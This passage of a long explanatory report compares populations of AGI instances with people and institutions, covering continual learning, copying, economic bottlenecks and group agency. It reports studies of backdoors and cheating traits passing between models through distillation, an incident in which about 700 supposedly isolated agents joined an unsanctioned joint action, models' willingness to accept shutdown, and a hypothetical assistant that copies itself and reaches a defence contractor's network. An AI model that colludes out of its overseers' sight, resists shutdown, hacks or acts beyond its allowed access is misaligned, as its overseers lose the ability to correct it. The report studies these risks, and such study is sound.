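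The evidence on self-distillation is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one version, SDPO, taught a model a new programming task with less loss of other abilities than a standard method. But in *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model trained continually with SDPO forgot more than with the standard method and sometimes collapsed. The teacher in SDPO is a version of the student, so a fault in one can reinforce the same fault in the other. In O'Neill and colleagues' test, forms of distillation in which the student wrote its own answers retained 27% to 31%, less than direct training on varied examples.

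Google's Nested Learning changes the design of the model instead. Some of its layers adapt quickly to new information while others change slowly and preserve old knowledge. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning, told Transformer that this design probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The published tests do not show a solution yet, but most used small models, and a leading developer could have better methods. *CLaaS* cites evidence that larger models forget more, so greater size may not help.

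Meanwhile, a developer can collect new experience, mix it with older training data and release an improved model every few weeks or months. An AGI built this way would learn less readily than a person between releases, but each release could pass on what was learned to millions of instances in a day, including those that had no part in the new experience. Patel imagines a central AI that continually absorbs its copies' experience, which would require a much better solution to forgetting.

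### Hidden traits

A student model can also pick up traits that its developer never meant to transfer. Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers and trained a student on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, even though its training data never mentioned them. The preference transferred when both models came from the same original model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

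A likely reason is that the teacher's preference comes from a small shift in its internal workings that also slightly alters everything else it writes. If the student started from the same weights, the easiest way for it to reproduce those alterations is to make the same shift, which also gives it the preference.

Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text made predictions that explained 38% of the variation in those outputs. A simple linear formula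 explained 27%, and the predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's words explained none.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues gave one teacher a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Another teacher cheated in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

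Transfer is much stronger between models with a common origin, but it can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every comparison student did.

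| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Removing suspicious words from the training data therefore offers limited protection, especially when a developer trains a new model on text from its own earlier model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive even a faithful paraphrase of the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes examining the new model's weights instead. A hidden trait changes the weights in nearly the same way whatever dataset the teacher writes, while the changes due to the task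 vary. A developer can therefore train on several datasets and look for the weight change they have in common. This method isolated the trait in seven test tasks without anyone specifying the trait in advance.

### Flaws and stolen weights

Copying a model's weights copies its errors as exactly as its skills. If a medical model has a false belief about a drug dose, every copy has it too, and one copy is unlikely to notice another's mistake. Human pupils don't pick up all of their teacher's errors or tacit knowledge, because they misremember, disagree and learn from other people. Continual learning doesn't protect against errors, since most of the facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught their models were false.

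Copying also spreads corrections. A hospital that discovers a bad habit among its surgeons has to retrain them one by one, whereas a developer can replace every instance it controls with a corrected version. Making the correction is the hard part. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Retraining until the behaviour stops may leave traces. O'Neill and colleagues taught models facts by repetition, which raised the probability the models gave to each fact's wording. When the models could no longer answer any question about a fact, a median of 69% of that rise remained. The developer can go back to an older version, but this also discards everything useful the model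 has learned since.

Weights that are easy to copy are also easy to steal, and two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive. A rival that hires ten of a company's engineers gets what those ten people know, and the company loses them. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's skill without paying for the training, while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and won't get later updates or the memory states of the owner's instances without stealing those too. The stolen copy also has all the original's flaws, including any backdoor the developer never found.

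## What the four properties add up to, and whether the result differs in kind

The case for a large combined advantage depends on one property raising the value of another. For example, a company that trains one employee in a difficult procedure gets one skilled employee, whereas a developer that trains one AGI instance can copy the result to every other instance it runs. Each lesson is therefore worth more when there are more copies.

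### How the properties compound

Suppose that learning a country's tax code takes 1,000 hours of study. Ten thousand accountants would need 10 million hours in total. If one AGI instance studied for 1,000 hours and its developer then made 10,000 copies, that would be six minutes of study per copy. Copying also makes some skills worth teaching that no employer would pay to teach a person. Decades of study might make sense for a skill that each copy uses only a few days a year.

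The effects of speed and persistence multiply. An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does about 49 person-years of work in a year, or the working hours of a forty-year career in about ten months. But those hours amount to a career only if later work builds on earlier work, and current agents lose details whenever software summarises their context. An agent with poor memory is closer to a series of temporary workers who rely on shared notes.

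Speed also shortens the time before a new skill is ready to copy. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could simulate or replay many lifetimes of experience to train one specialist, then start as many copies as are needed. They think it plausible that the shared knowledge of such systems would eventually grow much faster than human culture, because people have to compress what they know into words that others must then interpret.

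Scalability matters most where research keeps getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A developer could probably run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, and could pause them when the project ended. Those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

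Faults also compound, because a fault that one instance picks up can reach every copy, and fast copies that work all night will repeat it many times before anyone notices. A developer also can't simply multiply the highest figures for each property, because speed and the number of copies depend on the same chips.

### A formula for a whole project

A simple model brings these pieces together:

project time = W + C / s + R / (N × s × e)

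- W is the time spent waiting on the world, in years.
- C is the longest chain of dependent thought, in person-years. Each step in it needs the result of the step before.
- R is the remaining work, in person-years, which a group can divide.
- N is the number of workers.
- s is the number of person-years of work that each worker does in a calendar year, so it covers both speed and working hours.
- e is the share of the group's effort that is left after coordination and duplication.

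Amdahl's law combines everything that faster thinking cannot shorten into one fraction. This formula also separates the chain of sequential steps, which only faster workers can shorten, from the work that extra workers can share. The formula has no symbol for transferability, but transferability keeps training time out of the total.

A hypothetical project requires 10,000 person-years of work, 4 of which must be done in sequence, plus a year of waiting. All the numbers are illustrative. The human group works at 100% efficiency, which is generous, and the AI groups work at 20%.

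| Group | Waiting | Chain | Remaining work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 100,000 instances at human pace | 1 year | 4 years | 6 months | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 instances at 50 times human pace | 1 year | 29 days | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 instances at 50 times human pace | 1 year | 29 days | 4 days | 1.1 years |

The last group supplies 1,000 times as much useful labour as the people but finishes only about 14 times faster, because nearly all of its time is spent waiting. Ten times as many instances would save about three days. If efficiency fell from 20% to 2%, the project would still take less than 1.2 years, so even very poor organisation would delay a group this large only slightly.

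Waiting matters far more. If the project required three years of waiting instead of one, the people would need 17 years and the instances would need 3.1, so the gain would fall from about 14-fold to under 6-fold.

A workforce of this size is plausible. It does the work of 5 million full-time employees, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could support 7 million digital workers in October 2025, though the first human-level systems may need much more computing power per task. A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes every instance can do every part of the work. If none of them can do an essential part, the project stalls until a person does it.

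### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold and leaked. The economist Michael Kremer later based a theory of production on the idea that one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such components "weak links" and expects them to slow the economic gains from AI.

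Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the idea with a standard formula for total output:

Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If output is then unlimited on every task but one, total output equals the output of that one task.

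Now suppose that AI makes output unlimited on a share a of equally important tasks. If the effort that goes into the other tasks stays the same, then

gain in total output = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The gain is larger if the people who did the automated tasks move to the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the limit for that case, where the exponent becomes −1/(1 − σ).

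| Share of tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so the first row shows roughly what unlimited free software would add. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The table gives the same figure when σ is 0.2. But when σ is 0.5, output doubles, or quadruples if people move, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy full of AGIs.

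The history of technology gives reason for caution. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones observes, nobody is 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, engines and the internet.

The comparison is less discouraging for AGI than it looks, because computers got vastly better at a limited set of tasks, whereas an AGI would by definition widen the set. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with existing machines improving at their historical rates. Still, an AGI confined to cognitive work would leave physical tasks as weak links until robots could do them.

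Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, which reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues in its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson and colleagues, as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

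In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to two features of Jones and Tonetti's model. First, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Second, the model has no digital workers who can take over tasks from slowly improving people. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. The first objection is only partly right, because money and attention do go to bottlenecks but can't remove some of them, such as the time a long drug trial takes.

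Even for AI research, where the data should be best, economists cannot yet tell whether more thinking makes up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and labor are good substitutes (σ of about 2.6). But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the leading models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero, meaning that extra thinkers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company split its computing power between research and training as OpenAI did in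 2024.

Weak links slow the benefits of AI because every link in a chain has to hold. Jones warns that they may also speed up the harms, because an attacker needs to break only one.

### A test with an unlimited budget

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, and find it hard to argue that this would not be a step change from AGI to ASI. This is an appeal to intuition, but their definition of ASI allows a rough check. Suppose 20,000 experts work on a problem for ten years, which is 200,000 person-years. An ASI would have to do the same work in one year. The large AI group from the example would need about 0.2 years for the divisible work and 0.08 years for a four-year chain of sequential steps, leaving about eight and a half months. It would pass if the problem involved less waiting than that and if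 its median-level members could do what the experts did.

Whether the difference is one of kind depends partly on deadlines. In the example project, an unlimited hiring budget would cut the time for the divisible work to almost nothing, but people would still need a year of waiting and four years for the chain. That makes at least five years, while the instances need 1.1. If the project is a vaccine for an epidemic already under way, the instances can do something that people cannot, but if nobody minds waiting fifteen years, both groups can do it and the instances are only faster.

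The balance between the chain and the waiting matters as much as the deadline. A project with a 40-year chain and one year of waiting would take people with unlimited funds 41 years and the instances about 1.8. With a six-month chain and three years of waiting, the figures are 3.5 and about 3 years, a difference that hardly matters. A rich organisation can also shorten some chains by guessing, for example by starting ten versions of the second step before it knows the result of the first, then discarding nine. This works when there are only a few plausible outcomes, but ten possibilities at each of six steps make a million combinations.

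### Many ordinary minds and one exceptional one

This arithmetic treats person-years as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models make the same assumption. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli's alternative separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. More copies increase only the second. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, automating half of the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, however many copies ran. Automating 90% would raise the limit to about 370-fold. Better AI also needs enough copies, because a fixed stock of chips does less of each task when it has to cover more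 of them.

Part of the gap between the students and Radford is training, though, and AGIs could share training unusually well. A student might close much of the gap with decades of study, and a developer would need to provide the equivalent training only once. The rest is talent, or whatever lets some people see which question to ask. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic field, including chess, and that the big improvements come from better judgement about where to look. A million median-level instances could do a great deal of searching, but they would all have roughly the same judgement.

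The lack of an exceptional mind matters less where a computer can check each answer, because only one of the copies has to succeed. It matters most in work such as choosing a research programme, where good judgement is rare and it may take decades to find out whether the choice was right.

### Kelly's objection

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly compares a single scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with humans on the top rung. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly also thinks designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them, and Kelly expects that with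 AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better."

Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* responds with an example from baseball. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at running, throwing, hitting and every other part of the job, so ranking them above the author doesn't require a single scale.

That reply is weak when applied to a median-level AGI, which would be better than people at some things and worse at others, so the comparison has to be made task by task. But Kelly's comparison with machines is less reassuring than he intends, because industry changed the world without any single machine outdoing people at everything. A developer could likewise train many specialists from one model and send each task to the right one.

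Kelly's essay lends some support to the claim that AGI would differ in kind. His list of possible minds has separate entries for a mind like ours but faster, one that can clone itself exactly, one that stays united with its clones, and one that survives by moving between machines. He would call these minds different from ours but not superior. He also attacks "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything published so far and thinking hard. In the project formula, this is a claim that W is large, which is convincing for biology but much less so for mathematics.

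### Could models trained on human ideas form new ones?

A model learns mostly from human writing, and so from concepts people already had. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein and colleagues' report, suggests that this may impose an "abstraction barrier". On this hypothesis, computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires connecting physical reality with symbols, which only an agent with experience of the world can do. AI systems might then be superhuman only in speed and memory.

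The report illustrates the idea with a model whose training text is as large as today's but contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a related test in 2025: give an AI system the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it finds general relativity. He said no system could yet do so.

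*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction between combining existing concepts and inventing new ones, and calls the shortfall a "vocabulary gap". The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework, and making a new framework. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two groups, including proofs of new theorems and AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert Go commentators. However, a result can be very important without involving a new basic concept.

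The philosophical argument supports the barrier less than it might seem to. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Lerchner mainly argues against the claim that AI systems could be conscious. A system without experiences might still form concepts that predict the world well, and prediction is what most scientific and practical work requires. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues built a very simple learning program that developed abstract concepts, by their working definition, and used them to apply old knowledge to new situations.

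*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues found concepts inside a chess engine that human players did not have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Because people could learn and use these concepts, the result counts against a strict barrier. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an engine can test an idea over millions of games entirely on a computer, which nobody can do with a new idea about force or disease.

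The pre-Newtonian example also sets an unfair standard. No single person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. People took more than two centuries to get there, using telescopes, running experiments and learning from each other's mistakes, and the imagined model can do none of this. Hassabis's test is fairer in the information it provides, but almost every human would fail it, so failing it would not put an AGI below human level. However, because humanity occasionally produces an Einstein, a whole population of AGIs that failed the test would be below humanity.

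Genewein and colleagues reply that even if the barrier held every instance near human level, large groups of instances could still go far beyond it. Their reply holds for problems that a group can solve with existing concepts, which probably include most engineering and a good deal of science. But a group can't solve a problem that needs an idea none of its members can form. For such problems, developers would need systems that form concepts from raw observations and test them by acting in the world. Those systems would learn only as fast as their experiments ran.

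## Comparison with firms, governments and research communities

A large organisation already has something like all four properties. A government department can employ hundreds of thousands of people, keep a control room open day and night, and apply a rule written a century ago. Its recruits learn from manuals and files what earlier staff worked out. If AGI only did these things somewhat better, it would resemble a very well-run government department, and Bach would be right that it adds more power but not a new kind.

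### The four properties in institutions

| Property | Large institution | Population of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff think at human pace, many cases at once | Current models write at 11 to 21 times the pace of speech |
| Scalability | Up to 2.1 million staff; years to train a specialist | Perhaps 7 million digital workers on one developer's 2025 chips |
| Persistence | Shifts, successors and archives | Nonstop work and exact backups, but unreliable long-term memory |
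| Transferability | Manuals, courses and apprenticeships | Exact copies, but no reliable way yet to merge what they learn |

As Sotala argued, hiring lets an organisation handle more cases at once but doesn't speed up work that must be done in sequence. A tax office can process millions of returns in a season, yet one taxpayer may wait weeks for an answer to a letter. Fast AGI instances could do both jobs sooner. Slow reactions do benefit everyone else, because governments can often restrain a misbehaving company before it has decided what to do next.

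Organisations grow by hiring people, usually ones already trained elsewhere. A hospital might fill a surgeon's post in a few months, but an American surgeon spends at least nine years in medical school and residency, so hospitals as a whole could not double their surgeons within a year at any salary. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that copying digital minds could produce, within a fraction of a lifetime, population growth that would take humans centuries, until hardware or something else ran short. A developer short of chips would also have to wait, but factories can add chips faster than medical schools can add surgeons.

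Institutions outlive their members, but companies do so less often than the objection implies. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. The typical half-life was about a decade in every sector, and an old company was about as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one. At that rate, one company in eight survives for 30 years and one in 32 for 50. A takeover can end a company's separate existence without ending its work, so organisations lose what they know more slowly than these figures imply. Universities, churches and states can last for centuries.

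No AI model has lasted nearly that long, and developers often withdraw models within a few years. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to keep digital minds' lives short, because an owner can delete an outdated one and immediately run a fully formed copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. A population of instances might therefore turn over far faster than any human workforce, without waiting for replacements to grow up and train.

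### Why good companies do not take over the world

Institutions fall furthest behind in transferability. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asks why every industry isn't full of the descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago. Evolution needs entities that vary, face selection and replicate themselves. Companies vary greatly in efficiency, and the bad ones sometimes go bankrupt, but a company can't copy itself. A new division or spin-off may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. One reason, according to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, is that much of a company's character comes from a few key officers, who can't be copied.

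A successful restaurant chain can open thousands of nearly identical branches by simplifying the work until a manual and a short course can convey it. Nobody has found a way to do the same for the judgement of a good research director or the trust within a team that has worked together for ten years.

A company staffed by AGIs could copy its workers along with its files and working habits. It could also run variants of itself and keep the best, which would let companies evolve in a way they can't now. Selection might still be slow, because a thousand copies can try different strategies at once but may all have to wait years for the results.

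### Patel's automated firm

Patel develops this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like*, using Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the example. Copies of an "AI Sundar" replace all 30,000 middle managers. They set the strategy for every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Copies of one successful team could work on a thousand projects at once.

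"Mega-Sundar" is the central AI that absorbs what the copies learn, and it might also have specific insights written directly into its weights. A human chief executive sees only filtered reports, but mega-Sundar could in principle take in every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions. Much of that computing power would be used to simulate plans, including how regulators would respond to an acquisition.

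Patel also expects the automated firm to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own ends instead of their employer's. Firms might then grow much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging work inside a firm can be cheaper than negotiating a contract for each task, so lower internal costs should allow bigger firms. Patel doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy.

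Patel's 25% confidence applies to the picture as a whole, and parts of it seem less likely than others. The central system seems less likely than copying a team because it depends on solving the problem of forgetting. The absence of conflict is also doubtful, because instances of one model have declined to co-operate in experiments when they couldn't rely on each other.

Even if the staff of such a firm agreed perfectly, the conflict of interest could reappear between its AI managers and its shareholders. Patel notes that the managers would know nearly everything about the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Human employees sometimes leak documents, resign in protest or deliberately work slowly when managers do something wrong. A workforce of copies that shared the chief executive's aims would do none of this, so the shareholders would lose a source of warnings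 when they most needed it.

### What copies may lack

Human groups gain from dividing up work and from having members who differ. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much copies of an AI with different prompts can gain from their differences. They observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that most of the groups' benefit comes from working in parallel.

Research communities depend more than companies do on members who disagree. Rival laboratories pursue different hunches, and a scientist can build a career on showing that a famous result is wrong. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth tends to win because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. A field staffed by copies of one model would lack such rivals unless someone introduced them, perhaps by using models from several developers or training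 some on different evidence. Replacing every copy with a newer model would bring in a new generation quickly, but the new model might reach the same conclusions if it learned mainly from the old one's output.

Institutions also have access to knowledge that nobody has written down. A branch manager may know that a supplier is close to failure because the supplier's accountant said so over lunch. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) contrasts how the three typically get information: markets seduce people into revealing it, bureaucracies command them to hand it over, and machines scavenge for it or simulate it. Scavenging works badly when people have reasons to hide what they know. Citizens who fear their government conceal their opinions, and more computing power won't recover those opinions from the records. AGI instances could ask people, offer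 them something in return and earn their trust over time, but thinking faster would do little to speed up earning trust.

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, whereas an AI system can't. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. These limits matter less for AI instances that work inside a company, because they can act through the company's legal standing. An AI system without an owner would need a person to act on its behalf or a change in the law.

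People who lose a court case usually comply, partly because they see the court as legitimate and accept that it had the right to decide. AGI systems in a data centre would not acquire that legitimacy just by making more accurate judgements. A government that relied on them might face more resistance than one that made worse decisions through familiar procedures.

Institutions also face correction from outside. Gwern describes a company as a fast process of planning inside a slow process of selection. Managers make millions of decisions, and the company eventually profits or goes bankrupt in the market, which reveals almost nothing about which decisions were responsible. This feedback is wasteful but hard to fake, so it limits how far a clever plan can depart from reality. Elections test governments in a similar way. Patel agrees that an automated firm would still need this outside test, because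 larger firms judge more of their decisions by internal measures.

Danzig adds auditors, inspectors and judges to the list of outside checks, and suggests controlling intelligent machines as organisations control junior officials, with probation, supervision and wider duties for those who do well. Because machines can be copied, probation for one instance would provide evidence about every copy, at least in similar situations, so testing them would take much less effort than testing people. But if the test missed a flaw, every copy with that flaw would be given wider duties at the same time. Danzig also warns that societies took centuries to develop controls on bureaucracies and markets, and will have less time to react to machine intelligence.

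### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people argue that superintelligence has long existed in the form of corporations, since an aerospace company can design a rocket that no single engineer could. The economist DeLong (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. Danzig likewise classes machines, bureaucracies and markets together as artificial intelligences. All three reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as bits, prices or entries on a form, then find patterns in them, and their results can be hard to predict or explain. He argues that people once found bureaucracies and markets alien too, but became used to them.

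Under the definitions used by Bostrom and by Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must outperform existing corporations, so those corporations can't be superintelligent, but this is only a point about how the word is used. It is more useful to ask how an organisation outperforms its best member, and whether a large group of AGIs would do so differently.

Division of labour makes a group broader than any individual, since one member can know about engines and another about navigation. It doesn't help much when the task is to have one very good idea. For that, a group can collect many suggestions and choose the best, but the gains from adding more suggestions shrink quickly. Suppose the quality of suggestions averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the group always recognises the best one. The table shows the average quality of the winning suggestion, both for independent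 suggestions and for suggestions with a correlation of 0.5.

| Members | Independent suggestions | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 | 116 |
| 100 | 138 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 134 |
| 1 million | 173 | 152 |

A single mind whose ordinary suggestions scored 150 would do slightly better than a thousand independent people. With the assumed correlation between members, which is more realistic than independence for copies of one model, a thousand members do only about as well as 55 independent ones.

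Groups also do not reliably recognise the best idea. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world team" of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. A committee of Go players would probably have voted down AlphaGo's Move 37 if one of its members had proposed it.

These limits apply to a crowd of median-level AGIs as much as to a corporation. A corporation is therefore a good model for the quality of the crowd's ideas, but a poor one for the crowd's speed or how easily the crowd can grow and copy what works.

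Some writers reject the comparison of AGI with separate minds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the picture of a superintelligence with its own interests to the science fiction of the 1990s. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to markets and state bureaucracies, as means of reorganising information that people have created. The comparison fits a model that summarises documents better than it fits an agent that works for hours towards a goal. It also doesn't rule out agency, because corporations are social technologies too, and people often find it useful to explain what corporations do by what they want.

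### When many instances count as one actor

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known theory of how an organisation can be an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's conditions for agency, under which an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. List (2021) holds that corporations, courts and states can be agents "over and above their individual members", and draws a parallel with AI.

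List and Pettit popularized a problem that shows why a group's views can't always be a simple tally of its members' views. Three directors should build a factory if and only if demand is high and the site is safe. One director believes both, another believes only that demand is high, and the third believes only that the site is safe. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority opposes building. To be consistent, the board must adopt at least one view that most of its members reject.

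Under List's conditions, AI instances don't form a group agent just because they have identical weights. A thousand instances answering unrelated customers have no shared view of the world and no joint plan. A smaller team with a shared record, an agreed goal and a way to settle disagreements comes much closer to meeting the conditions, even if its members run on different models.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, whatever goes on inside the group. Its example is a standard learning system with two parts, a "critic" that learns to predict rewards and an "actor" that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did. The test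 has to exclude goals that are satisfied whatever happens, because any behaviour fits them. To count as an agent, a system must change what it does when circumstances change.

The unity of copies therefore needs to be measured in each case. Two instances of one model may have opposed aims, for example if one is instructed to sell a house for as much as possible and the other to buy it for as little as possible. In one incident that METR (2026) investigated, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated contacted one another, and about 700 of them took part in an unsanctioned joint action.

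Copies of a model don't automatically regard each other as the same individual. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models that another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences was running elsewhere. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1% of responses. The researchers then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" refers to without mentioning wishes or plans.

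| What the model learned to identify with | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts shutdown if an identical deployment takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% |

A version that learned to identify with its running process never called the copy "me". The version that identified with its weights accepted an identical replacement 74% of the time and an unrelated one 18% of the time. When the researchers gave models control over a successor, those that could see themselves in more than one place tended to build it as their own continuation. The models made these choices in written scenarios, which don't show how well copies would co-operate on real work, but the results suggest that a developer could make copies more or less inclined to act as one,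 perhaps without intending to.

Courts and lawmakers will have to decide how to count AI actors before philosophers agree on an answer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult several other AI systems, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The owner can't tell which system was responsible, or whether the assistant and its copies count as one actor or eighteen.

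Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and would act only through a secure digital certificate, so each official action would lead back to an owner. The managing AI would have a reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system might waste the company's money and computing power. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, which legal penalties could influence. The proposal would give AI systems the legal standing and market correction that institutions already have. But it relies on the slow selection that Gwern describes, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed.

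### Institutions that use AI themselves

All these comparisons are between a population of AGIs and institutions made only of people, but real institutions would use AGI too. Genewein and colleagues call human performance "a moving target" for this reason. They consider defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of humans. They prefer their other definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet if using AI makes people far more capable.

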